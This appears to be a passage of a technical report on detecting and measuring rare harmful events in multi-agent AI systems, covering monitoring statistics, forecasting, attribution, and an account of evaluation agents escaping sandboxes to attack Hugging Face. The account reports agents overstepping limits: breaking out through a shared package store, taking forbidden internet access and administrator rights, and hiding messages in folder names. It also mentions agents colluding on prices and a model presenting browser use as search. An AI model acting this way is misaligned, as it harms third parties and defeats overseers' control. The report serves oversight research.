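These figures assume that reviewers recognise every leak they read. If they miss one in ten, the 65% falls to 61%. A 10% sample is also a million groups, far too many for people to read. A team of ten who each read 50 groups a day would get through about 10,000 in a month, with a 1% chance of seeing a leak. If the same team read the detector's 10,000 flags, it would see about nine. Although about 99.9% of the flags are false, reading all 10,000 can find about 900 times as many leaks, on average, as reading a random sample of the same size.

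### What silence shows

A review of 10% of the groups has a 35% chance of finding nothing, even though ten groups leaked a record. The supplier then has to decide what the silence means. If dangerous groups occur independently at a rate *p*, the probability that *n* reviewed groups contain none is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*np*)

The chance of finding no cases in *n* groups falls to 5% when *np* is about 3, where *p* is the rate of cases. After finding none, the supplier can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For a million groups with no cases, the limit is three in a million, which would still allow 30 leaks in the month.

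Reviewers with recall *r* find cases at a rate of *rp*, so the limit becomes 3/(*rn*). Even if the supplier reviewed all ten million groups with a recall of 90% and found nothing, the true rate could be as high as one in three million. At that rate, if the business grew tenfold, it might have 33 leaks a month, or somewhat more by chance. To show that its present deployment averages less than one leak a month, the supplier would have to review 33 million groups and find no leaks, and that many groups would take more than three months to collect.

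Recall is the least certain number in this calculation. The supplier can plant leaks and count how many the reviewers find, but finding all of 20 planted leaks shows only that recall is probably above 86%, and only for leaks of that kind. If the reviewers would never recognise a leak through a newsletter, *r* is zero for that route, and finding none, however long they look, puts no upper limit on how often such leaks happen.

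The same rule limits tests of detectors. To establish a false positive rate below one in 1.1 million, a tester would need to run the detector on about 3.3 million harmless groups with no false alarms. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* has 583 harmless traces for comparison with its main decomposition attacks. If a monitor raised no false alarms on them, a tester could conclude only that its false positive rate was below about 0.5%.

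Developers face this limit before release as well. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that takes past conversations, removes the old model's last response and has the new model write a replacement. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a test of a million conversations.

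Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, give the details. When they compare rates as ratios, they replace *K* cases in *N* conversations with

(*K* + ½) / (*N* + 1)

so that a count of zero does not become a rate of zero. No cases in 100,000 conversations becomes five in a million. That is a sensible best guess, but the rule of three allows a rate six times as high.

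### Cases that come in clusters

The rule of three also assumes that groups behave independently. Agents can break this assumption by influencing one another. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, later runs picked up instructions that an earlier run had left on GitHub. A common cause also breaks the assumption. If the supplier sends a badly worded instruction to a thousand clinics, they may all start leaking in the same week.

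Suppose that *n* groups fall into clusters of *m*, and that ρ is the correlation between two groups in the same cluster. They then carry about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent groups. For a million groups in clusters of 1,000 with a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 100.9, so they are worth about 9,900. Silence from all of them limits the rate to roughly one in 3,300, not three in a million. That would allow about 3,000 leaks among ten million groups.

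For rare events, a correlation of 0.1 means that if one group in a cluster leaks a record, each of the others has about a 10% chance of leaking one too. Leaks then come about a hundred at a time. The supplier could average ten leaks a month but have them all in about one month out of ten, and even a perfect search of every group would find nothing in the other nine. If the leaks were independent, a month without any would occur about once in 22,000 months.

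Spreading a sample over many clusters recovers much of the lost information. Ten thousand groups from ten complete clusters give about as much information as 99 independent groups, while ten groups from each of 1,000 clusters give about as much as 5,300. To spread the sample this way, the supplier has to know what makes groups alike, such as a shared prompt, model version or week. If the log contains no leaks, the supplier can't estimate the correlation from it. It could use the correlation for a more common event, such as harmless files passing through the folder, but leaks might cluster differently.

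Clustering can also help reviewers. One confirmed leak gives them good reason to read the rest of its cluster. False alarms cluster too, so if a popular letter template sets off 2,000 of them, a reviewer may be able to dismiss them all at once.

### Reviewing in two stages

The usual remedy for false alarms is to have a second, more thorough detector check what the first one flags. If the supplier's second detector is as good as the first and its errors are independent of the first's, it keeps eight of the nine leaks and only ten of the 10,000 harmless groups. About 45% of the remaining flags are real leaks.

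Independence is a strong assumption because the harmless groups that the first detector flagged are unusual ones, such as groups that published a letter with the patient's permission, and the second detector may well flag them too. If it flags one in ten of them, 1,000 false flags remain and fewer than 1% of flags are correct. The supplier has to measure the second detector's false positive rate on groups that the first one flagged, because its rate on ordinary traffic could be much lower.

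A second stage also lowers recall, to 81% if each detector catches 90% of the leaks that reach it. A looser first stage would raise recall. With a recall of 99% and a false positive rate of 1%, it would nearly always pass on all ten leaks, but the second stage would have 100,000 groups to process.

A simple program can be a better first stage than a language model. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) looks for runs in which an agent appears to have succeeded but has not. Reviewers who checked the 10% of runs that a small text classifier ranked as most suspicious would catch 72% of these false successes, compared with 13% if the strongest language-model judge chose the runs. Half of the classifier's flags were right, but the figures imply that about 7% of all runs were false successes. In the supplier's deployment, where the target runs are far rarer, about one flag in 75,000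 would be right at the same recall and false positive rate.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* (2008) addresses the base-rate problem with waiting-time policies, which set when to respond to signals instead of acting on every one. Suppose the supplier's ten million groups are spread evenly across 100,000 clinics. In a month, about 9,500 clinics would have at least one false flag, but only about 470 would have two or more. If the supplier waited for a second flag before investigating, it would have far fewer clinics to check, but it would miss any clinic that leaked a record only once.

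### Sampling by suspicion

The supplier may want to find some of the leaks and also estimate how many there are. It can do both by giving suspicious groups a higher chance of review and counting each leak found as 1/*q* leaks, where *q* is the probability that its group was chosen for review. On average, this gives the right total, as long as every group had some chance of review.

Suppose the team can read 10,000 groups a month, split evenly between groups the detector flagged and a random sample of the rest. It reads half the flagged groups and finds four or five of the nine leaks there. Each counts as two, so the estimate is usually close to nine. The tenth leak is in one of nearly ten million unflagged groups, each of which has about a one in 2,000 chance of being read. The team misses this leak almost every month, and when it does find it, the estimate rises by about 2,000.

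The method therefore finds far more leaks than uniform sampling, but it gives little information about the leaks the detector misses. If 5,000 reviews of unflagged groups found no leaks, those groups could still contain up to about 6,000 by the rule of three. A combination that nobody had listed would probably also be in those groups.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use the same correction to measure how often a model gives a harmful answer to a particular question. They alter the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more likely, sample *k* answers from the altered version, and calculate

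(1/*k*) Σ [*p*(*x*ᵢ)/*q*(*x*ᵢ)] *h*(*x*ᵢ)

where *p* and *q* are the probabilities of answer *x*ᵢ under the original and altered models, and *h* is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. This needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than asking the original model repeatedly. It could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

Repeated sampling can reveal harmful behavior that a single sample would probably miss. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 dangerous questions when asked each one once, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when asked each one 10,000 times. Rewording a question, even without trying to trick the model, could also change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

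The correction works only if the altered model can produce every answer that the original can. Angell and colleagues ensure this by mixing in some of the original model's probabilities. They tested single answers from models whose internals they could access. For longer exchanges, they give a formula that calculates the weight by multiplying one ratio per turn. Such products tend to vary more with more turns, so the method may need many more samples for long runs by several agents.

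A tester can also estimate the probability of a rare event by splitting it into a series of more likely stages. If each of six stages has a one in ten chance of following from the one before, the last has a probability of one in a million, but the tester needs only a modest number of trials to estimate each step. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) does this by repeatedly concentrating on the prompts that have produced the most extreme responses so far. With as few as 200 evaluations, it estimates how often models produce excessively long or repetitive text.

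For the clinic, there could be three stages: the records agent saves a patient's details to a file, the web agent opens the file, and the web agent posts it. A tester would already have to know this route to use these stages. The resulting probability would also apply only to the tester's own mix of tasks. Eshra and colleagues likewise warn that their estimates, which come from artificially generated prompts, do not measure how common a behaviour is in deployment.

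### Extrapolating from near misses

A forecast can go beyond the range of the available data if near misses follow a regular pattern. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give each query an elicitation probability *p*, the chance that the model's response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Even if no test produces the behaviour, some queries come closer than others. They convert each probability to a score

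ψ = −ln(−ln *p*)

and let *S*(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Results from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggest that for the highest scores

ln *S*(ψ) ≈ *a*ψ + *b*

The method fits this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extends it. Setting *S* to 1/*n* gives the score that about one query in *n* will exceed, which is the forecast for the riskiest query in a deployment of *n*:

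ψ(*n*) = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*

It follows that −ln *p* shrinks by the same factor every time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁴ and one in 1,000 has one above 10⁻³. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3, so the forecast shrinks it by a quarter again at each step:

| Queries | Riskiest query's probability | Source |
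|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | Test |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | Test |
| 10,000 | 0.56% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 2.1% | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues tested the method by having a model write up to 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast *p* for the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000. In most of these tests, *p* was the probability of one particular sentence, which is quick to calculate but misses other ways of giving the same information. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the true value 72% of the time, compared with 34% for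 the new method.

In a smaller test with sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. The forecasts were also right 75% of the time about whether the riskiest query would succeed more than half the time. These results are useful for behaviour that a developer has not yet seen, but the deployments were at most a thousand times larger than the tests, and both always drew on the same kinds of query.

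To apply this to linked groups, the supplier would need to score how close each group came to a leak. It could rerun a group's tasks a hundred times in a sandbox and count how often a record reached the public page. For most groups the count would be zero, so the supplier might have to score partial progress instead. No published test shows that such scores would fall on a straight line.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, explain where the forecasts go wrong. Apart from a small remainder, they split the error into three parts:

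forecast − actual = *T* + *C* − *G*

*T* is noise from the limited number of test scores, and it usually makes the forecast too high. *C* depends on whether the true pattern curves away from the line, and it can make the forecast too high or too low. *G* appears when the deployment contains a rare, risky kind of input that the test lacked, and it always makes the forecast too low.

They also tried the method on real prompts that a public dataset marks as toxic, using the probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, a forecast from 250 prompts for another 2,050 was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low. The forecast can therefore be far off even when the deployment is only about eight times the size of the test.

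Their remedy is to train the model until its worst cases follow the line. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this training cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60 and also made leaks much less likely. But they had to include the rare kinds of input in the training and tested only on new examples of the same kinds.

### When a new tool changes what is possible

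Extrapolation is least reliable when a new tool or channel makes a new combination of abilities possible. Suppose the clinics' web agents can't read the shared folder until the supplier gives them access in May. In April, the agents have only three of the four abilities they need to publish a record, and no other route exists. Every group's probability of a leak is zero, which gives a score of minus infinity, so there is no line to extend, even with ten million more groups from April. Once the web agents have access in May, the rate of leaks depends on how often the agents save patients' details in the folder and what the web agents do with them.

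In practice, the change may be harder to see because the supplier gives the new tool to only a few clinics, so ordinary traffic looks much the same as before. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sets of inputs can be almost identical by standard statistical measures and still have very different worst cases in a large enough deployment. They also point out that a better forecasting method can't solve this if scores on common inputs carry little information about scores on rare ones.

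Across several releases, OpenAI's simulations based on past conversations predicted the rates of 20 kinds of undesirable behaviour, typically to within a factor of 1.5 of the rates after release. For GPT-5.4, however, assuming no change from the previous model did about as well overall. The largest error for that model was in how often it would use a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 of every 100,000 responses, and the true figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. OpenAI also warns that past conversations may stop being representative after a new tool is released. The method generally simulates one response at a time, so it would not show a combination that develops between agents.

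The supplier therefore has to start counting again whenever it adds a tool. If it gives a newsletter tool to 1% of its groups, it has only 100,000 relevant groups after the first month, however many years it had previously gone without detecting a leak. If it reviews all of them with 90% recall and finds no leaks, the leak rate could still be as high as about one in 30,000. At that rate, giving the tool to every group would cause more than 300 leaks a month. A closure calculation could identify the new combination before the first clinic received the tool, if its rules covered newsletters.

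## Testing whether a result needed the combination

When a search finds a linked group that did something alarming, the log shows that the group could do it, but not whether any member could have done it alone. If the obstacle was access, as in the clinic, the agents' permissions may answer this. Claims about skill are harder to check, because somebody has to run the agents again and compare how the group does with how each member does alone. The investigators judged that the agents in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face could not have succeeded alone, which is at least partly a claim about skill.

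### Four comparisons

As an invented example, suppose two agents try to break into a test server. Each succeeds in 10% of its runs alone, and as a team they succeed in 35%. A tester can compare the team with four alternatives:

| Alternative | Success rate | Team's lead | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent alone | 10% | 25 points | One member was good enough |
| Best of two independent agents | 19% | 16 points | Two attempts are better than one |
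| One agent with both budgets | 24% | 11 points | More work produces more success |
| The same team without communication | 20% | 15 points | The team had better instructions or roles |

If two agents each succeed 10% of the time, independently of each other, both fail 81% of the time (0.9²), so at least one succeeds 19% of the time. Having two attempts could therefore account for nine of the team's 25 extra percentage points, which leaves an excess of 16 points.

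This calculation applies to a single task. If one server in ten were easy and the rest were impossible, each agent would still succeed 10% of the time on average, but a second agent would add nothing. A tester with several tasks should therefore calculate the independent rate for each one and then take the average. Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, do this with a pool of solo runs. If *s* of *n* runs succeeded, the chance that *k* runs picked at random include a success is

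1 − C(*n* − *s*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. In one puzzle game, 6 of 64 solo runs succeeded, which gives 25.9% for the best of three. Teams of three that could communicate solved the game 90% of the time.

When a single agent gets the group's whole budget, the tester has to say whether that means tokens, time, money or tool calls, since these can all differ. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) proposes a rule for unequal budgets. To support a claim that the team gained from working together, the comparison system must have used at least as much of the chosen resources as the team. To rule out a gain, it must have done as well as the team with no more resources. If one agent matched or beat the team by reaching 35% with half the tokens, the team gained nothing from coordination. If the agent fell short of the team's score, reaching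 only 20% with half the tokens, the test would be inconclusive.

The tester must also decide whether to give the single agent the whole group's permissions. In *AgentWorld* (2026), a test of long collaborative tasks, the single-agent baseline gives one agent every role and item, and that agent solves 28.6% of the tasks. Giving one agent everything is a good way to find out whether the work needed several agents' skills. It would be pointless in the clinic, because an agent with both sets of permissions could obviously publish a record.

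To remove communication, a tester keeps the agents, tools and instructions the same and blocks only what passes between the agents. This is hard because agents can coordinate through shared files and pages as well as messages, so the tester has to block all of these. Anthropic had agents set prices in a simulated market, and they colluded almost immediately when they had a private channel. After the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by using a public listings board.

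Blocking messages also leaves each agent with less to read, which could change its behaviour whatever the messages contained. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi deals with this by replacing each message with one of similar length from a different question. In one experiment, five copies of the small model Llama 3.1 8B chose among four candidates. Evidence that all five could see favoured the wrong one, and the evidence for the right one was spread among them:

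| Arrangement | Correct |
|---|---|
| Independent agents that vote, with nearly the same number of tokens as the debate | 1.0% |
| Debate with real messages | 18.2% |
| Debate with irrelevant messages | 24.8% |
| Random choice | 25% |
| One agent with all the evidence | 92.5% |

The debaters scored 17 points higher than the independent voters, but agents that received irrelevant messages did even better, probably because the real messages kept reinforcing the wrong answer. When an agent and its four peers all named the wrong candidate, the agent changed its answer 4% of the time in the real debate and 63% of the time with irrelevant messages. The model is old and weak, but the experiment shows why a tester should not rely on one comparison, since comparing the debaters only with the independent voters would have suggested that communicating produced the gain.

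### Dividing the credit

Let *v*(*S*) be the probability of success when only the agents in the set *S* take part. For two agents A and B, the interaction contrast is

*v*(AB) − *v*(A) − *v*(B) + *v*(∅)

where *v*(∅) is the probability that the result happens without either of them. In the example, the contrast is 0.35 − 0.10 − 0.10 + 0, or 15 points. The excess over independent attempts is 16 points because two independent agents sometimes both succeed, so their combined rate is 19% and not 20%. The difference matters more when the agents are good. If each succeeded 60% of the time alone, the contrast would be negative even for a team that never failed, so the tester should use the independent rate of 84% for comparison.

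With three agents, the tester can subtract everything that single agents and pairs explain:

*v*(ABC) − *v*(AB) − *v*(AC) − *v*(BC) + *v*(A) + *v*(B) + *v*(C) − *v*(∅)

Terms of this kind are known as Harsanyi dividends, and *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies the theory behind them to language-model agents. The number of terms doubles with each agent, so people often want a single figure per agent. The Shapley value supplies one. It imagines the agents joining the group one at a time, records how much each raises the success rate when it joins, and averages this over every possible order. For agent *i* in a group *N* of *n* agents,

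φ*ᵢ* = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

where the sum covers every set *S* of the other agents. In the two-agent example, A adds 10 points if it joins first and 25 if it joins second, so its share is 17.5 points, and so is B's.

Suppose the clinic has one records agent and two web agents, either of which can post the record. The Shapley shares are 2/3 for the records agent and 1/6 for each web agent. Removing one agent at a time and measuring the drop takes less computation, but it would give both web agents zero because each can stand in for the other. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) calls this problem mutual masking. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) nevertheless removes one agent at a time, on the grounds that the full calculation is intractable.

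Shapley shares can't show whether a capability is joint. Two agents each get half the credit whether they can succeed only together or either could succeed alone. The interaction contrast is +1 in the first case and −1 in the second.

The exact calculation needs a success rate for every set of agents. Ten agents form 1,024 sets, so testing each set a hundred times would take 102,400 runs. With 30 agents there are more than a billion sets. A tester can instead estimate the shares from a random sample of the orders in which agents could join, which introduces some error. Another option is to treat all agents with the same role as one. A group of 1,000 agents in four roles then has 16 combinations to test, but the results would not show how many agents of each kind were necessary.

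### When teams do better than one agent

Park and colleagues report the clearest case of a joint capability. Their agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and played unfamiliar games from the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, sharing a folder and a log of findings. On the game LP85, all 64 solo runs failed, while teams of five solved it in 65% of 20 trials. Sixty-four failures are compatible with a solo success rate of up to about 4.6%, but even at that rate, at least one of five independent agents would succeed only about 21% of the time. A single agent given five times the usual number of actions never had a success rate above 10% on any level.

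However, when five agents had to share one agent's budget, the team did worse than a single agent. The teams were also told to choose different approaches, which may have helped even without any exchange of findings. Park and colleagues note that newer models such as GPT-6 Astra now easily do well on the benchmark, so LP85 may need a team only if the agents are relatively weak.

Across all 25 games, teams of five solved 8.0%, compared with 2.2% for the best of five independent agents. It would take 33 independent agents to match a team of five. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, teams of two did no better than the best of two independent agents. Park and colleagues suggest that communication helps when agents can check whether a partial result is an improvement, as when they clear a level of a game. Many dangerous tasks allow such checks. For example, an intruder knows at once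 whether a password works.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compared one agent with four team designs on six benchmarks, with the same limit on the total number of steps. On financial analysis, a team with an orchestrator scored 0.631, compared with 0.349 for a single agent, a relative gain of 80.8%. Agents that never communicated, and whose answers were joined together by a program, still gained 57%. About 70% of the improvement therefore came without any exchange between agents. On a planning task in the game Minecraft, every team did worse than the single agent, by 39% to 70%. The teams split a short sequence of steps into separate jobs and used up their budget on coordination.

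Other comparisons have also reduced the apparent benefit of teams. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) found that one agent could match or beat a team on questions that take several steps of reasoning, if both had the same number of thinking tokens. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined nine published studies and found 123 comparisons in which a team beat a single answer from one agent. In 53 of them, the team's lead disappeared when it was compared with several independent answers combined. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so the share of leads that disappear may be lower across the field.

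It is unclear whether the results of Anthropic's vulnerability search required agents to work together. Within the core code, the swarm and the independent agents found about as many vulnerabilities per token. But the swarm kept finding new vulnerabilities at a roughly constant rate, and its agents built their own tools and specialised. A fairer test would give independent agents the swarm's full token budget and its freedom to search anywhere.

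In another Anthropic experiment, swarms of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build an online fantasy game. The games were bad whether or not the agents had set roles or a designated chief executive. Agents running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 abandoned many code changes because of conflicts, especially in large swarms. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts, mostly by each working in separate files. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still had a high rate of accepted changes. Adding agents can also make them interfere with each other. When Anthropic had agents manage job queues on a system with limited bandwidth, the agents in one run made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117.

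Anthropic also found that copies of a model tend to make the same choices. In one trial, 18 of 30 agents gave a branch of their code the same name. Independent copies may therefore waste effort on the same idea, and a team could beat them just by dividing up the options. Assigning each independent agent a different approach in advance would test whether this explains the team's advantage.

### Looking for synergy in the log

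Detecting a joint capability from the log alone would avoid the need for new runs. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) offers a statistical test for synergy, which is information that several agents' actions provide only when taken together. For example, if two agents each hold a random bit, you need to see both bits to know whether they match, because either one alone gives no information about that.

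Riedl had groups of ten agents play a guessing game. Each agent named a number, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't see each other's guesses and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. One of the tests calculates

*I*(*V*ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁) − Σ *I*(*X*ₖ,ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁)

where *V* is the group's error, *X*ₖ is agent *k*'s guess, and *I* measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A positive result means that the group's current error predicts its next error better than the individual guesses do, even with their separate contributions added up. Riedl compared the results with shuffled data, to check that they did not arise by chance.

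Taken together, the groups showed strong evidence of synergy. But only about 3.5% of individual groups passed the usual 5% significance threshold, so the test is of little use to an investigator with the log of a single group. Synergy alone did not predict success. Groups did better when they had both synergy and redundancy, meaning that the agents' actions also carried overlapping information.

In Riedl's task, a single agent that chose the total itself could easily find the target by halving the range each round, and Riedl did not try to show that a group could do better. Synergy can show that agents' behaviour fits together, but a group can have it on a task that any member could do alone.

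### Replaying the log with one part removed

An investigator can also rerun the event. In the clinic, this means restoring the folder and the web agent to their state at 09:19, just before the agent opened the patient's letter, and running the agent a hundred times. The investigator then repeats the runs with the letter removed, or replaced by a harmless one of the same length. If the record appears on the public site in 60 of the first hundred runs and in none of the others, the leak depended on the letter.

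A language model may act differently each time, so the test needs many runs. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) keeps the steps before a chosen point as recorded, has the agent decide again at that point, and compares the distributions of outcomes. Removing one step at a time can mislead if a failure needs two mistakes. If the other mistake stays in place, each step looks fully responsible, and their shares of the blame add up to about 200%. If the agent is likely to correct the other mistake in the rerun, each step looks almost irrelevant. Shah's Shapley estimate gave the two steps 0.44 and 0.45, which sum to 0.89, close to the correct total of 0.91, but this was in a small artificial model with a known answer.

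Replay shows what a particular result depended on, but not everything the agents could do. Without the letter, the web agent posts nothing private, but an agent trying to obtain the record might find another way to get it. If the clinic had a second web agent, removing the first might not change the result, even though publication would still take two agents. Replay therefore complements the comparisons with single agents but can't replace them.

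Restoring a state exactly is also difficult. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) used a fixed program in place of a model and saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. The restored copies always agreed with each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers. Saving that position too made every copy match the original. An investigator should therefore compare a replay with the original log rather than rely on agreement between replays.

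In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) replayed the recorded code of 71 failed runs from AppWorld, a benchmark with simulated apps. Only 42 replays matched the original run in printed output, database changes and test results. Resetting the random numbers before each interaction raised this to 68. Without the reset, 66 matched if the comparison ignored printed output. Ignoring it might be good enough for replaying fixed code, but a live agent could react to the different text.

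Both studies used environments that the researchers controlled. In a real case, a website may have changed, or its owner may have fixed the flaw the agents used. Real actions such as payments are also unsafe to repeat, which is why Shah's demonstrations use simulated tools. The original model may no longer be available either. Kim and colleagues left Claude Sonnet 3.7 out of two benchmarks because Anthropic had retired it. Even the same hosted model can give different answers to identical input, because its calculations vary slightly with the other requests the server is processing. If a replay fails under changed conditions, the investigator can't tell whether the original success was luck. If a newer model succeeds alone, that doesn't show that the older one could have.

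### How many runs a test needs

A tester needs about 120 runs of each arrangement to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 35% and 19% at the usual 5% significance level. The tester needs far more runs when successes are rare. If each agent succeeded once in 1,000 runs and the team succeeded 3.5 times in 1,000, the tester would need about 19,000 runs of each arrangement.

Replaying a rare event from the beginning may be impractical. If one linked group in a million publishes a patient's record, an investigator needs about three million runs for a 95% chance of seeing it again. Starting the replay later can greatly reduce the number of runs needed. If the web agent posts such a letter half the time once it is in the folder, five runs from that point have a 97% chance of including a leak. Those runs don't show how often the records agent saves such letters, so the investigator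 has to estimate that separately.

### Identifying the responsible agent and step

Replay takes a lot of compute, so many researchers have a language model read the log and name the agent and step that caused a failure. The main benchmark for this is Who&When (2025), which contains 184 failed runs of multi-agent systems. According to Naagarajan and Streif, the original study identified the exact step in 25.5% of failures in automatically generated systems and 8.8% in hand-built ones.

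Results have improved, particularly for the generated systems. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports these figures for a method that uses Claude Opus 5:

| Type of system | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Automatically generated | 71.2% | 55.2% |
| Built by hand | 63.8% | 29.3% |

Naming the right agent is easier than naming the right step because there are fewer agents than steps. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) found that a GPT-4o judge chose the right agent in 59.8% of the hand-built cases but the right step in only 6.9%, so it often blamed the right agent for the wrong action. Near misses are also common, and they could still save an investigator a lot of reading. In *DeFA* (2026), one method found the exact step 27.2% of the time and came within three steps 60.9% of the time. Naagarajan and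 Streif warn that the labeled step is more likely to fall at some positions in a run than at others, so they measure how much a method improves on guesses based on position alone.

Specialised training can help. *AgenTracer* created labelled examples by replaying runs and inserting faults, then used them to train a small model that outperformed much larger general models on Who&When. *Who&When Pro*, a successor published in 2026, has 12,326 failed runs, each made by replaying the start of a successful run exactly and then inserting one error. According to *ReCast* (2026), it keeps only the cases in which the run then failed. The labels are therefore much better grounded than a reader's opinion, though inserted errors may differ from natural ones. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) describes the task as nearly solved for the benchmark's single-agent runs and tests only on 1,750 multi-agent runs.

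The usual task in these benchmarks is to name one responsible agent and one decisive step, so even a perfect score would not show that a method could explain a joint capability. In the clinic, the leak would not have happened unless the records agent had saved the letter and the web agent had posted it, so naming only one of them would leave out half of the combination.

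## What the logs showed in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during internal evaluations of how well OpenAI's models could hack. To measure this, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block such dangerous work. The agents also ran without the instructions and automatic reviewer that OpenAI uses in its products. The incident is therefore poor evidence of how well OpenAI monitors its customers' agents. It is a better test of what people can learn from logs, because several groups have reconstructed parts of it from different records.

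The evaluation, ExploitGym, asks each agent to break into a program through one particular flaw and retrieve a secret string called a flag. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model in OpenAI's tests, and some of those are probably impossible. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in a sandbox intended to isolate it from the others and from the internet. However, the agents could all install software from a shared package store.

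The fullest account of what the agents did is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of the three investigators work for the evaluation organisation METR, and the third is chief scientist at Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and found that about 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. About 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

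### Warnings before the attack

On 12 May, during a training run, an agent left the first note to other agents in the package store, asking for a missing file. From the next day, other agents found such notes and added their own. OpenAI could have seen only some small files in a store that agents used mainly to fetch software. The agents had logged in with details that OpenAI gave them, so they broke no access rule. They also shared one login, so the account name would not have shown that several agents were involved.

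By 26 May, agents had found a way through the store to the internet, partly by using each other's notes. Around then, more than six weeks before the break-in, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access. The Stack reports that the team took no decisive action, and OpenAI doesn't explain why.

On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over the store. The next day, a security tool alerted staff to a port sweep, in which a program checks machines for open connections. Responders traced it to the evaluation and worked out that agents were using the store as a message board and as a way into the network, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. This was probably the best chance to prevent the attack. The responders had already found the link between the agents, so detection was not the problem. According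 to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or its significance. The alert may also have seemed routine because agents in a hacking test are supposed to look for weaknesses.

Heavy use by the agents made the store unavailable late on 4 July. Staff investigated the next day and found an unauthorised administrator account and other signs of a break-in. They treated the problem as a compromised server. They took the store offline, blocked the flaws, removed the shared login and had a clean replacement running by 6 July. OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July. The repairs closed the routes that agents had used, but the agents still tended to look for new ones. By 8 July they were leaving messages in the new store, this time in folder names.

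An agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 started the main board at about 23:00 UTC that evening. It had decided that its task was impossible, so it created a folder whose name asked for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. OpenAI dates the first message in the new store to 16:01, but Wijk and colleagues found that PHASEONE10841 had started creating test folders about seven hours before it asked for help. The entry at 16:01 was probably one of those tests. The store's log would record both a test and a message as the creation of a folder, so only the agent's transcript shows when it began to use folders for messages.

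### How the two companies made the connection

On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them on the board. Early on Saturday 11 July, the same agent got a Hugging Face server to disclose files. Another agent reproduced the method and shared it, and hundreds of agents left other projects to join in. That afternoon, a different agent ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server. Less than 13 hours later, agents had administrator access across several groups of servers. OpenAI's timeline lists no internal alert during the attack.

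Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that language models sort the company's security alerts and that correlating several signals exposed the attack. The announcement described a swarm of short-lived sandboxes but said the model behind them was unknown.

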